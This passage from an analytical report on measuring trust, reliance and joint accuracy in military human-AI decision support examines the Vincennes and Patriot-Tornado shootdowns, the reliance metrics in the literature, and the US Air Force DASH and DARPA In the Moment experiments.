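The altitude error is harder to explain. One operator repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, while the readout on his console would have shown it climbing. Investigators suggested that stress had led him to fit the data to the attack he expected, or that he had mixed up the range and altitude figures.

The captain had little chance of noticing. The large screens in front of him showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but altitude appeared in real time only on small readouts at individual consoles. He was fighting Iranian gunboats and kept his own display on them, so he relied on an officer's spoken reports of the air situation. That officer hadn't checked his own readout either. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of the operators. The officer's trust in people was badly calibrated, and a questionnaire about trust in Aegis would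 not have measured that.

Aegis would have passed a test of its radar and computers alone. The inquiry called its performance excellent, said it had "functioned as designed", and concluded that the captain might not have fired had he relied only on its data. That verdict is fair for the sensors, but the display was also part of the design. The investigating officer recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the IFF zone follow the selected aircraft. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays when he released the findings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

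Better screens might not have saved the flight. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that the report was decisive, because the aircraft was heading for the ship from a partly military airfield and had not answered repeated warnings. Both were American officers judging an American crew, and the inquiry found nobody culpable. Even so, both agreed that the crew's reports contradicted the ship's data, and the recordings confirm this.

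### The Patriot and the Tornado, 2003

On *Vincennes*, the team made the wrong decision even though the computers had the right data. In Kuwait on 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery acted on a wrong classification from its own system and destroyed an RAF Tornado, killing both crew members.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British board of inquiry's findings. The Patriot classified the returning Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot's programmed criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent to base. The aircraft also failed to answer the battery's IFF (identification friend or foe) signal. Ground crew had found the aircraft's encrypted IFF working before engine start, but the board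 thought its power supply had probably failed later without triggering a cockpit warning.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to catch the mistake and few means of doing so. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture and could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board judged that the missing codes made the accident more likely, although they might not have helped if the Tornado's IFF had lost all power. The army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms.

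If the crew had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. In the formula, the chance of a right decision given this wrong advice was very low, and much of the reason was external to the crew. A questionnaire might have shown that they had high trust in the Patriot, but it would not have shown that they were missing radio equipment.

The British and US governments described the loss differently. The British board listed eight kinds of contributory factor, and the defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's faulty IFF and found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an American military news story. The two accounts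 are compatible, but a reader of the American one might fix only the aircraft's IFF, whereas the British one also gives reason to examine the Patriot's software, its crews' training and the routes that coalition aircraft flew. When one nation owns the aircraft and another the launcher, each can test its own equipment and still miss how the two will interact.

A designer cannot learn from either inquiry how often such failures happen, because people investigate disasters but seldom the occasions when a crew ignored a false alarm. Both systems also followed programmed rules and did not learn from data as current AI does. But the inquiries record how wrong information reached a person, or how correct information did not, in a level of detail that laboratory experiments rarely match.

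### Cost and repeatability

Testing the AI alone has practical advantages. An engineer can run a new version on 10,000 recorded aircraft overnight and repeat the run exactly after every change. Officers cost more, get tired and remember the aircraft they saw last time. Wrong advice is also rare, so at aid A's error rate, researchers would need about 2,000 decisions to collect 100 that followed it. They can plant extra errors, as Liu and colleagues did, but users who notice that an aid is often wrong may treat it differently.

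These are good reasons to run fewer user trials and to choose them carefully. Suppose again that users decide correctly 95% of the time when the advice is right. Aid A's team will then score between 90.25%, if users catch none of the aid's errors, and 95.25%, if they catch them all. Aid B's team will score between 83.6% and 95.6%. If average accuracy is what matters, measuring how many errors users catch is therefore much more valuable for aid B.

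Testing the AI alone is cheaper, but that does not justify choosing an aid by that test. Aid A would come first every time, and the air force would buy the aid that produces the worse team. An update can also change the user's situation without changing overall accuracy. If the errors move from small drones to airliners, the overnight score may stay at 95% while the consequences become far worse. A sensible compromise is to test the AI after every change and repeat the tests with users when its errors, its display or its purpose change.

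### When the AI is much better than the user

A more fundamental objection is that once the AI is clearly better than a person, the person adds little or makes the result worse. *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues, 2023) discusses airport checks in which software compares a traveller's face with a document and a security agent approves or overrules the result. Software already matches faces more accurately than people do in many circumstances, so the agent's review may make the combined result worse. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues supports the objection, as does aid A, which scores 95% alone and 90.75% with its users.

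The objection is often correct about average accuracy under test conditions, but that doesn't mean only the AI needs testing. Cohen and colleagues note that many legal and ethical rules require a person to have the final say in consequential decisions. Where such a rule applies, the AI can't make the final decision alone, so a commander needs to know how far below 95% the team's accuracy will fall. A large drop would also be the best evidence for changing the person's role. Finding out whether the person adds anything requires measuring the person, the AI and the team.

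The objection also assumes that the AI will stay as accurate as it was in the laboratory. The National Academies report warns of "concept drift", in which the situation differs from the ones an AI was trained for, and an enemy has good reason to cause this. Suppose deception cuts aid A's accuracy to 60%. If its users still catch only 10% of its errors, the team's accuracy is 61%. If they caught 70%, as aid B's users do, it would be 85%. Deception might also lower these catch rates, since what deceives the AI may also deceive the user. As a civilian example of people coping with the unexpected, Cohen and colleagues cite the pilots who landed an airliner on the Hudson River after geese struck both engines. That is only one favourable case, and on *Vincennes* human judgement made things worse.

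A third option is to divide the work, giving the AI the parts it does better and the person the rest. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 review assigned separate parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 synthesis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, but the studies differed in too many other ways to show that the division was the cause. An air-defence unit could, for example, let the AI sort routine traffic and leave ambiguous aircraft to an officer. That arrangement would need its own trial, because the officer would see only hard cases and might lose her sense of what normal traffic looks like.

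### What a test of the AI alone can settle

Some faults can be found by testing the software without a user. The British board thought that the Patriot's criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Running the software on recorded flights of coalition aircraft descending to their bases would probably have exposed the false alarm with little effort. An aid that fails such a test should go back to its engineers before officers spend time on it.

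Testing the AI alone also helps researchers design a good user trial. Invented errors may be easier for users to catch than real ones, which would make the team seem better than it is. A record of the AI's own errors, sorted by type of aircraft, weather and jamming, lets researchers show users realistic wrong advice. It also shows where the AI is too weak to use at all.

After a failure, the same kind of evidence helps investigators narrow down the cause. Because *Vincennes* had recorded its radar data second by second, investigators could establish that the airliner never descended before the missiles hit it. They could then look for the error in how information passed from the console to the captain, which a better radar would not have changed.

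## Choosing measures of trust and reliance

Joint accuracy can show that officers do better with one aid than with another, but not whether they lose accuracy by accepting wrong labels or by rejecting right ones. A designer improving the aid needs to know which, because the remedies differ. Researchers often start with the easiest measure, asking users what they think of the system.

### Questionnaires

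A trust questionnaire asks users how far they agree with statements about a system, usually on a scale of five or seven points. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), participants responded to four such statements after judging 16 hotel reviews with an AI's help. Three were about whether the AI was trustworthy and reliable, and one about whether it would keep the user's best interests in mind.

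The last statement concerns the system's good faith rather than its accuracy. *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a common distinction between trust in a system's performance and trust in its good faith. An officer might think an ally's aid is accurate and still suspect that the ally designed it to protect its own aircraft first. If researchers combine her answers into one score, a middling result can hide that suspicion.

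The timing of the questions also matters, because a single score at the end of a trial cannot show whether the experience changed users' trust. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how a US Army laboratory collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, mostly with armed drones and robots. Eleven members of one platoon answered before and after training on a drone, after the platoon's missions, and after larger company missions. This schedule lets researchers separate the effect of the training from that of seeing the drone work or fail.

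The laboratory wrote its own questionnaire because developers had tested the standard ones mainly on civilians and on young personnel with little field experience. Its questions compared the machine with a "battle buddy" in life-threatening situations. The researchers used factor analysis to find groups of questions that people answered in similar ways. One of the four groups contained positive questions about trust, yet it counted negatively, a problem that a simple total score would have hidden. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version may not measure trust clearly, and partly blamed confusing two-part questions.

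Even a sound questionnaire predicts behaviour only loosely. In the experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their reliance on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice. The ratings accounted for about 18% of the variance in that behaviour. One reason may be that people rate the system as a whole in a questionnaire but decide whether to follow each piece of advice separately.

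Schemmer and colleagues found that participants with higher trust scores switched to right advice slightly more often but resisted wrong advice slightly less often. When the researchers highlighted the words on which the AI based its verdict, participants switched to right advice more often, though the result was borderline statistically significant. Average trust barely differed, at 4.40 out of 7 with highlighting and 4.45 without, so researchers using only the questionnaire would have missed the change.

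A seven-point scale also cannot show by itself whether trust is calibrated, since no level of accuracy corresponds to five out of seven. A simple addition is to ask the officer how many of the aid's next 100 labels she expects to be right. If she says 95 and the aid gets 80 right, she overtrusts it by 15 labels in 100.

### Answering before and after the advice

To measure reliance, researchers usually have the user answer alone, see the advice, then answer again. The West Point experiment used this design, as did 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

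Researchers need the officer's first answer because her agreement with the aid does not show whether she relied on it. If both label an aircraft hostile, she might well have given the same final answer without the advice. Researchers can see whether the advice changed her mind only when she and the aid disagree at first.

In real use, the label is often on the screen before the officer has formed a view. Schemmer and colleagues warn that asking users to answer before they see the advice changes the task, because they have already thought about the case and may stick to their own answer. They suspect that this partly explains why their participants, without the highlighting, switched to correct advice in only about 30% of the cases where they should have. Such a test may therefore understate how common automation bias will be on duty and overstate algorithm aversion. An officer with ten seconds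 to decide may also not have time to answer twice.

Schemmer and colleagues suggest getting round this problem by predicting the user's first answer from the answers of people who did the same cases without AI. Alternatively, researchers can randomly assign officers to see the advice at once or not at all, then compare the two groups' accuracy separately for cases with right and wrong advice. This measures how much the advice helps and harms on average, but doesn't identify which officers changed their minds. A laboratory that can run both designs should probably use the two-answer version to find out how people go wrong and the advice-first version to estimate how often they will do so on duty.

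### Two rates of reliance

Schemmer and colleagues turn the two answers into two rates:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the user switches to the right advice, out of all cases in which she was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the user keeps her right answer, out of all cases in which she was right at first and the AI was wrong.

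Suppose an officer labels 100 aircraft as friendly or hostile, sees the AI's labels and answers again. The numbers are invented.

| First answer and advice | Cases | What the officer does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | Keeps her answer | 56 |
| Only the AI right | 24 | Switches in 18 | 18 |
| Only the officer right | 14 | Holds firm in 7 | 7 |
| Both wrong | 6 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

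Her relative AI reliance is 18 out of 24, or 75%, and her relative self-reliance is 7 out of 14, or 50%. She gets 81 cases right. Alone, she would have got 70 right and the AI would have got 80. If she had always known when to follow the AI, she would have got 94 right, because neither had the right answer in the other six cases.

She beats the AI by one point because she rightly holds firm in 7 cases and wrongly rejects the AI's answer in 6. Under Schemmer and colleagues' definition, her reliance is appropriate because the team outscores both of its members. That standard seems lenient, since she follows half of the wrong advice she had the knowledge to resist.

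Studies should report the two rates separately, because a change to the aid can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations with examples switched to right advice more often than those who saw which features the AI had used, but resisted wrong advice less often than those who saw no explanation. A combined score can hide such differences. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. These results give an air force little reason to expect that the explanations would stop officers believing false alarms.

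### What the mistakes cost

The two rates show how often the officer goes wrong, but not whether she follows the AI too often overall or follows it in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these faults by comparing the user with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They define reliance as the probability that the user chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. Our officer does so in 25 of 38 disagreements, 18 times rightly and 7 times wrongly. The calculation then needs four scores:

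- The baseline is the better of the officer alone and the AI alone, which is 80.
- The benchmark is the score of someone who judges perfectly, from the available information, whose answer is more likely to be right. It is at most 94.
- The constrained benchmark is the score of that same ideal person if she had to follow the AI exactly 25 times. She would follow it in all 24 cases where it alone is right and in one where it is wrong, and so score 93.
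- The officer's own score is 81.

The reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, is the difference between 94 and 93. The discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases, is the difference between 93 and 81. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the 14 points between baseline and benchmark, the most that teamwork could add, which gives 7% and 86% respectively. Telling this officer to trust the AI a little less would recover about one point, whereas helping her recognise doubtful labels could recover up to 12.

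Comparing her score with 94 may be unfair, since that figure is based on the assumption that something on the screen always shows who is right. Suppose she can only tell clear conditions from clutter. In clear conditions the AI is right in 17 of 20 disagreements, and in clutter she is right in 11 of 18. Her best option is to follow the AI in clear conditions and herself in clutter, which would score 84 and leave her three points short instead of 13. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate a range for the best achievable score. For the upper limit, they treat every case as recognisable. For the lower limit, they group similar cases and work out the best choice for each group.

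This method can give mistakes different weights, unlike the formula for joint accuracy. Somebody has to set the weights before the trial, and the nations in a coalition may not agree on them.

The distinction changed how researchers interpreted earlier experiments. Bansal and colleagues had given people law-school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were, and suspected that explanations had failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did rely on it too much, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. In a second experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers, so the experiment could hardly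 have shown successful teamwork.

A third reanalysis covers a study in which participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw the AI's prediction together with the question, while others answered first, as in the two-answer design. Answering first brought the amount people relied on the AI closer to the ideal, but made them slightly worse at choosing when to rely on it. This supports the warning that a two-answer test may make users seem less prone to over-reliance than they are.

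The method does not show why the officer picks the wrong cases. She may be misjudging either the AI or herself, and the two errors would need different remedies.

### Checking time, workload and body sensors

The officer takes some time over every label, so checking time provides data on every decision, even if wrong advice is rare. If it falls from six seconds to two over a week, she has probably stopped checking, and a commander can learn this before the aid makes a serious mistake. Time alone does not show that she checked well, but a log of what she opened can show whether she looked at the radar track or only reread the AI's reasons. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the underlying evidence rated their reliance on the AI lower, while people who used its explanations rated it higher. Researchers often try to make users engage more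 closely with advice, but Raees and Papangelis found that these researchers barely measure whether users do.

Workload ratings help to interpret a good or bad score. An officer who scores 81 and reports little strain may have attention to spare for the rest of the sky, or she may be accepting everything the system tells her. Participants rated mental demand in five of the 22 reviewed papers.

Body sensors are harder to justify. Heart rate and skin conductance rise with effort and alarm, so in an air raid they would rise whatever the officer thought of the aid. Eye tracking is more promising because it records what she looked at. On *Vincennes* it might have shown that nobody was looking at the altitude readout. A camera can record some of the same information more cheaply. Mezzacappa and colleagues clipped cameras to soldiers' uniforms to record how they handled the machines. None of these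 records can replace the two answers, because an officer can look carefully at the right readout and still decide wrongly.

### Competing definitions

Researchers have not settled on one way to measure reliance, and Raees and Papangelis found three approaches. Ten papers count every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, ten use Schemmer and colleagues' rates, and two assess whether the AI's influence on the user was helpful or harmful.

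The choice of measure can change how much the same officer appears to over-rely on the AI. In the invented example, the AI is wrong about 20 aircraft and she ends with its wrong answer for 13 of them, so by the first approach she over-relies in 65% of cases. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the six aircraft she had already got wrong on her own, so by their count she over-relies in 7 of 14 cases, or 50%. The narrower count is better for studying how advice changes minds, but the broader one is closer to what a commander needs to know, because a mislabelled aircraft is in the same danger whether or not the AI changed the officer's mind.

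The most common measure, used in 16 papers, was the accuracy of final decisions, which cannot separate the officer's contribution from the AI's. Twenty papers used lay participants and seven simulated the AI, so the measures have had little testing on people who do the job. Raees and Papangelis also note that most experiments record one-off encounters, although trust and reliance change with experience. They included only papers with an objective measure of appropriate reliance, so measurement in the wider field, where many researchers record only trust or agreement, is probably worse.

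### The case against calibrating trust

Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers apply trust calibration to problems it does not fit. In their example, a hiker in fog asks an AI which of two paths to take. It correctly recommends the shorter one, but that path has no trees, a storm breaks, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The advice was right and the hiker followed it, so by the usual measures the reliance was appropriate. Waiting for the fog to clear or calling a more experienced hiker might have been wiser, but these measures don't cover those options.

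Benk and Sokol base their argument on a distinction from decision theory. In a "small world", people know the possible actions and outcomes and can in principle work out the probabilities. In a "large world", they do not know all the outcomes, and their goals may change as they think. Calibrating trust requires a right answer to compare the advice with, and in a large world there may not be one. Even when there is, people can cope with uncertainty in ways other than accepting advice, such as following a rule or taking small steps. Benk and Sokol therefore want AI to help people choose a strategy and decide on their goals, as well as choose between options.

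The objection is weak when an aid labels something friendly or hostile, but much stronger when it recommends a course of action. For example, a staff might correctly accept an aid's advice on the fastest way to seize a bridge when the better plan was not to seize it.

The best reply is that the hiker's case needs a better scoring rule. The method of Guo and colleagues could give points for arriving safely as well as quickly, and could include waiting among the options. Benk and Sokol answer that this works only once someone has settled the goals, options and values, which is the hard part of a large-world decision. They are right, but a military trial can settle more than they allow. Before the trial starts, commanders can say which losses they would accept and which alternatives the staff should consider. Their list will be incomplete, and a good planner may think of an option outside it,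 so a human assessment needs to accompany the score. Benk and Sokol accept that trust still matters and that calibration suits well-defined problems. They also concede that judging the decision process is difficult, because few people would call the injured hiker's decision a success, however sound the reasoning was.

### Common faults

Some researchers count how often users switch to the AI's answer without checking whether that answer was right. This count can mislead, as a second hypothetical officer with the same 100 aircraft shows.

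| Measure | First officer | Second officer |
|---|---|---|
| Switches after disagreement | 25 of 38 | 25 of 38 |
| Final answers that match the AI | 87 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
| Switches to right advice | 18 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Resists wrong advice | 7 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Final score | 81 | 67 |

The officers have the same results on the measures in the first two rows, but the second officer scores lower with the AI than the 70 she would have scored alone.

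Using the wrong denominator can be just as misleading. The formula for joint accuracy uses the share of all right advice that ends in a right decision (74 of 80 for the first officer) and the share of all wrong advice that does (7 of 20). Together they give the correct 81%. Someone who uses her two reliance rates instead, 75% and 50%, gets 70% and concludes that the aid is useless. Published formulas also need care. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines accuracy after disagreement as correct final decisions divided by cases of initial disagreement. Taken literally, that is 81 divided by 38, or 213%. The intended numerator is presumably only the correct decisions among those 38 cases, which gives 25 of 38, or 66%.

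A test may also contain too few AI errors. The first officer's rate for resisting wrong advice is based on only 14 cases, so her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. Narrowing the margin to 10 points either way would take about 96 such cases, which would require a test with nearly 700 aircraft. Schemmer and colleagues avoided this shortage of errors by choosing reviews so that an AI with 86% accuracy was wrong half the time. That gives a firmer estimate of both rates, but the team's score in such a test is a poor guide to its score in normal use. Researchers can apply the rates to the real mix of cases only if users behave the same way when errors are rare.

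Plans raise a different problem because a course of action seldom has one right answer. A planner may take the AI's route, keep her own timetable and change the reserve. The method of Guo and colleagues cannot represent this mixed plan, because it allows only a choice between the user's answer and the AI's. When the answer is a single number, researchers can measure how far she moves towards the advice. If she estimates ten hours, the AI estimates 14 and she settles on 13, she has moved three-quarters of the way, but this does not show whether she should have. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have hardly begun to develop measures for generative AI, whose output often has no single right answer either.

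As a practical substitute, researchers can plant known faults in the AI's plans, such as a bridge too weak for the tanks that must cross it, and count how many faults the planner catches and how many sound parts she rejects. Experienced officers can then rate the finished plans without knowing which ones used the AI. At least two should rate each plan separately, since a gap between their ratings shows how much of the score is opinion.

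## What two coalition experiments measured

Two allied programmes have published figures from experiments in which military personnel worked with AI or judged its decisions. In the US Air Force's DASH experiments, American, Canadian and British operators used AI tools to plan simulated battles. In DARPA's In the Moment programme, whose methods Dstl also tried on British medics, participants judged AI systems that decide which casualties to treat first. The figures measure the quality of the DASH plans and whom medics would hand a decision to. They don't show whether people chose the right plans or whether handing over the decision would have been wise.

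### Three rounds of planning

DASH stands for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The Air Force ran the experiments in an unclassified building in Las Vegas so that companies and allies could take part easily. The users were battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* explains that the Air Force divides command into 52 choices, and each 2025 round tested software for one of them. Several companies and a team of military programmers wrote the tools in about two weeks. The developers often sat next to the battle managers and changed the software based on their comments.

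| Round | What the tools had to work out | Operators | Published speed | Published quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against something on the battlefield | US, Canada | Teams decided seven times faster with the tools | Machine errors "on par" with human errors |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon system to use against a target | US | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes by hand | Accuracy "on par" with people; one tool about 70% valid |
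| DASH 3, September 2025 | A full course of action | US, Canada, UK | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes by hand | Best tool 97% valid, people 48% |

The Air Force has not said how many operators took part in any of the rounds.

DASH 1 provides the clearest comparison of people with and without the tools. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official Air Force article, reports that battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their usual equipment, then faced a similar but not identical one with the new software. Their average decision time with the software was one seventh of what it had been without it.

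The other DASH 1 results describe the software rather than the teams. It responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, so it produced less than one and a half times as many valid solutions per problem it responded to. The errors reported as on par were also the software's and the people's. The researchers measured accuracy in both phases, so they presumably know how accurate the battle managers were with the software's help, but the Air Force has not published that figure. It would be the joint accuracy described earlier, which is the result a commander would most want.

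Everyone worked without the software first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Practice is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster, but it could easily produce a small gain in accuracy. Having half the crews start with the software would have solved this problem.

### Fast plans that did not all work

In September 2025 Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the project, told reporters that the machine's plans in the second round "weren't necessarily completely viable" (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that the software proposed infrared-guided weapons for use in cloudy weather. A battle manager could miss that mistake because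 the weapon might suit the target on a clear day.

The Air Force's own article on the round is more favourable. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true, because the people may have made just as many mistakes. Without the human error rate, a commander can't tell whether either was good enough. The only published rate is for one company's tool, whose recommendations were valid about 70% of the time. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, said that one change to an algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%, but that figure is a prediction.

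Estimates of the gain in speed vary widely. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. Claude's figures of eight seconds and 16 minutes imply that a set of plans arrived 120 times faster. Breaking Defense compared plans per second and calculated that the machines were 400 times faster.

A battle manager needs one good plan, so the useful measure is how soon she has one she can reasonably expect to work. Suppose that 70% of the machine's plans are valid, and that she takes two minutes to check each one and always judges it correctly. On average she will check 1.4 plans to find a valid one, which takes about three minutes, or about five times faster than 16 minutes. If she accepts the first plan without checking, she saves those three minutes, but the plan will be faulty 30% of the time unless the software is good at putting valid plans first.

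How the software ranks its solutions may matter more than their average quality. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Nobody can check 300 solutions during a battle, so the user will see only the few the software ranks highest. The Air Force has not published how many of those were valid.

In the final demonstrations, people working alone competed against people working with the tools. The Air Force's human-performance researchers recorded how well the operators did, how hard they had to work and how they interacted with the software. Researchers could use these records to answer most of the questions above, but the published results mainly cover how many plans the machines produced and how quickly.

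### The best tool against the typical planner

DASH 3 produced the most striking result of the series. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97% of the best tool's courses of action were "viable and tactically valid", against 48% of those that people made. (One trade magazine dates the round to December 2025, but an official photograph shows Ohlund briefing participants on 24 September.)

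The problems included planning an airstrike, finding new bases for aircraft whose home base had been damaged, and protecting a drifting navy ship. Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data.

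Ohlund pointed out that the software was also new to the problems, and that people and machines received the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents. But the company with the winning tool had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software. The comparison of under a minute with 19 minutes appears to leave out this human work. In a real operation, somebody would have to repeat it whenever the guidance or the list of available weapons changed.

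The comparison also pits the best tool against typical people, when it would be fairer to compare best with best or average with average. Picking the winner after seeing the results also favours whichever tool was lucky. If all seven tools had an 85% chance of producing a valid plan and each made 30 plans, the best of the seven would still score about 93% on average. Luck can't explain a gap between 97% and 48%, but it is a reason to expect the winning tool to do a little worse next time.

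The human figure is also uncertain, because the Air Force hasn't said how many plans the people made. If 12 of 25 were valid, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 67%. The Air Force also hasn't said who judged the plans, or whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine. A valid plan can still be a poor one, since a course of action that uses twice as much fuel as necessary might pass.

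Even with these reservations, the best tool probably produced valid plans more reliably than the operators did under these conditions. That is evidence that the tool is trustworthy, and a good reason to test it further. The conditions may have favored the tool, though, because the simulation did not fully include weather, and staff announced effects such as airfield closures by hand. A tool could do well in that setting and still send infrared-guided weapons into cloud, as the software in the previous round did.

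The larger omission is a score for the plans that people finally chose with the tools' help. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and gave the crew a starting point to build on, so at least some operators changed what the tools gave them. If they had accepted every plan from the best tool unchanged, 97% of their final plans would have been valid. People's own plans were valid only 48% of the time, so their changes might well have spoiled some good plans as well as repaired some of the few faulty ones. Without a score for the edited plans, it is unclear whether the editing helped.

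Henley also writes that operators' trust in the AI "steadily increased". The evidence is mainly the account of Nguyen, who had been sceptical, found the tools easy to use and said that her trust grew. Her account is sensible, since she treated the output as unfinished work, but she is one person speaking to the Air Force's public affairs office. With little extra effort, researchers could have tested trust more thoroughly by asking operators to rate each of the seven tools and checking whether they trusted the better ones more. The tools were probably of unequal quality, so if trust rose equally in all of them, the operators had become more trusting without learning which tools were better.

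The published figures do not separate the Canadian and British operators from the Americans. Their participation shows that allied operators can use the same tools, which has some practical value, but it does not show whether the three groups relied on those tools in the same way.

### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the tasks from the three earlier rounds. One program identified possible actions, another matched weapons to them, and a third built the course of action. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that four allied nations observed this experiment. Unlike the Canadians and British the year before, they did not operate the tools.

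Joining programs in this way can compound their errors. If each of three programs is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be right only 73% of the time. A person checking the final plan may find it reasonable and see no sign that the first program misjudged what was allowed. This makes accuracy figures more important than they were in 2025, but the Air Force has not published any for this round. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that the data analysis was still under way and that early trends showed much faster decisions. One captain said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single task a week earlier, and could do five or six with the tool. Some of that gain may have come from the team's week of practice.

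The Air Force Research Laboratory built an interface that looked the same whichever company's software ran behind it. Researchers could learn more from later experiments by keeping this interface and replacing one AI with another to see how people's decisions change. They could also use it to show people plans with known faults.

The Air Force held another round in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that software assessed crews in real time, both in baseline runs and in runs with the companies' tools, and that operators could see the results of each trial. Comparing the two kinds of run is the right approach, but the Air Force has again released no figures. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. A percentage of valid plans will be less useful for such problems, because competent planners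 will disagree about which plan is best.

### Matching an AI to a medic

DARPA's In the Moment program began with the problem of evaluating AI that makes difficult decisions. The agency's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) defines these as decisions on which trusted decision-makers disagree and for which no right answer exists. For example, two experienced medics with one stretcher may choose different casualties for good reasons. Evaluators can't calculate an ordinary error rate for an AI that makes such choices, because they have no right answers to compare them with.

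DARPA proposed to measure how closely an AI's choices resemble a person's, and then to test whether people are more willing to delegate decisions to an AI whose choices resemble their own. The programme's manager defines trust as this willingness to delegate (Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*). That is narrower than Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude, and closer to an intention to rely on the system. Delegation also goes further than using the AI as a decision aid, because the AI makes the decision. A medic's willingness to delegate may therefore differ from her willingness to consider the AI's suggestions.

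The researchers describe each person by attributes, which are tendencies that show up in difficult choices. The American experiment used four:

- merit focus, which is how much weight a medic gives to a patient's moral responsibility for what happened
- affiliation focus, which is how far she favours patients connected with her own military unit
- personal safety, which is how far she puts her own safety first when there is danger
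- search or stay, which is how far she prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones she has.

*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that one contractor's team developed to measure a medic's attributes. Researchers give the medic short scenarios that each force a choice. For example, a medic who gives high priority to the number of lives saved may treat several moderately injured patients before one who is severely wounded. The team records how strongly she shows a preference across many scenarios. This produces a spread of values rather than a single label, which allows for a medic who usually puts the number of survivors first but sometimes makes an exception.

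An accurate profile would need an estimated 30 to 50 choices per person in each scenario. That was too many to ask for, so the team collected fewer and used a statistical method to turn them into a smooth curve. The curve is easier to compare with an AI's behaviour, but smoothing doesn't supply the missing information. A profile based on a few choices may partly reflect which scenarios the medic happened to see.

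The team then compares her profile, P, with the AI's, Q, by a measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

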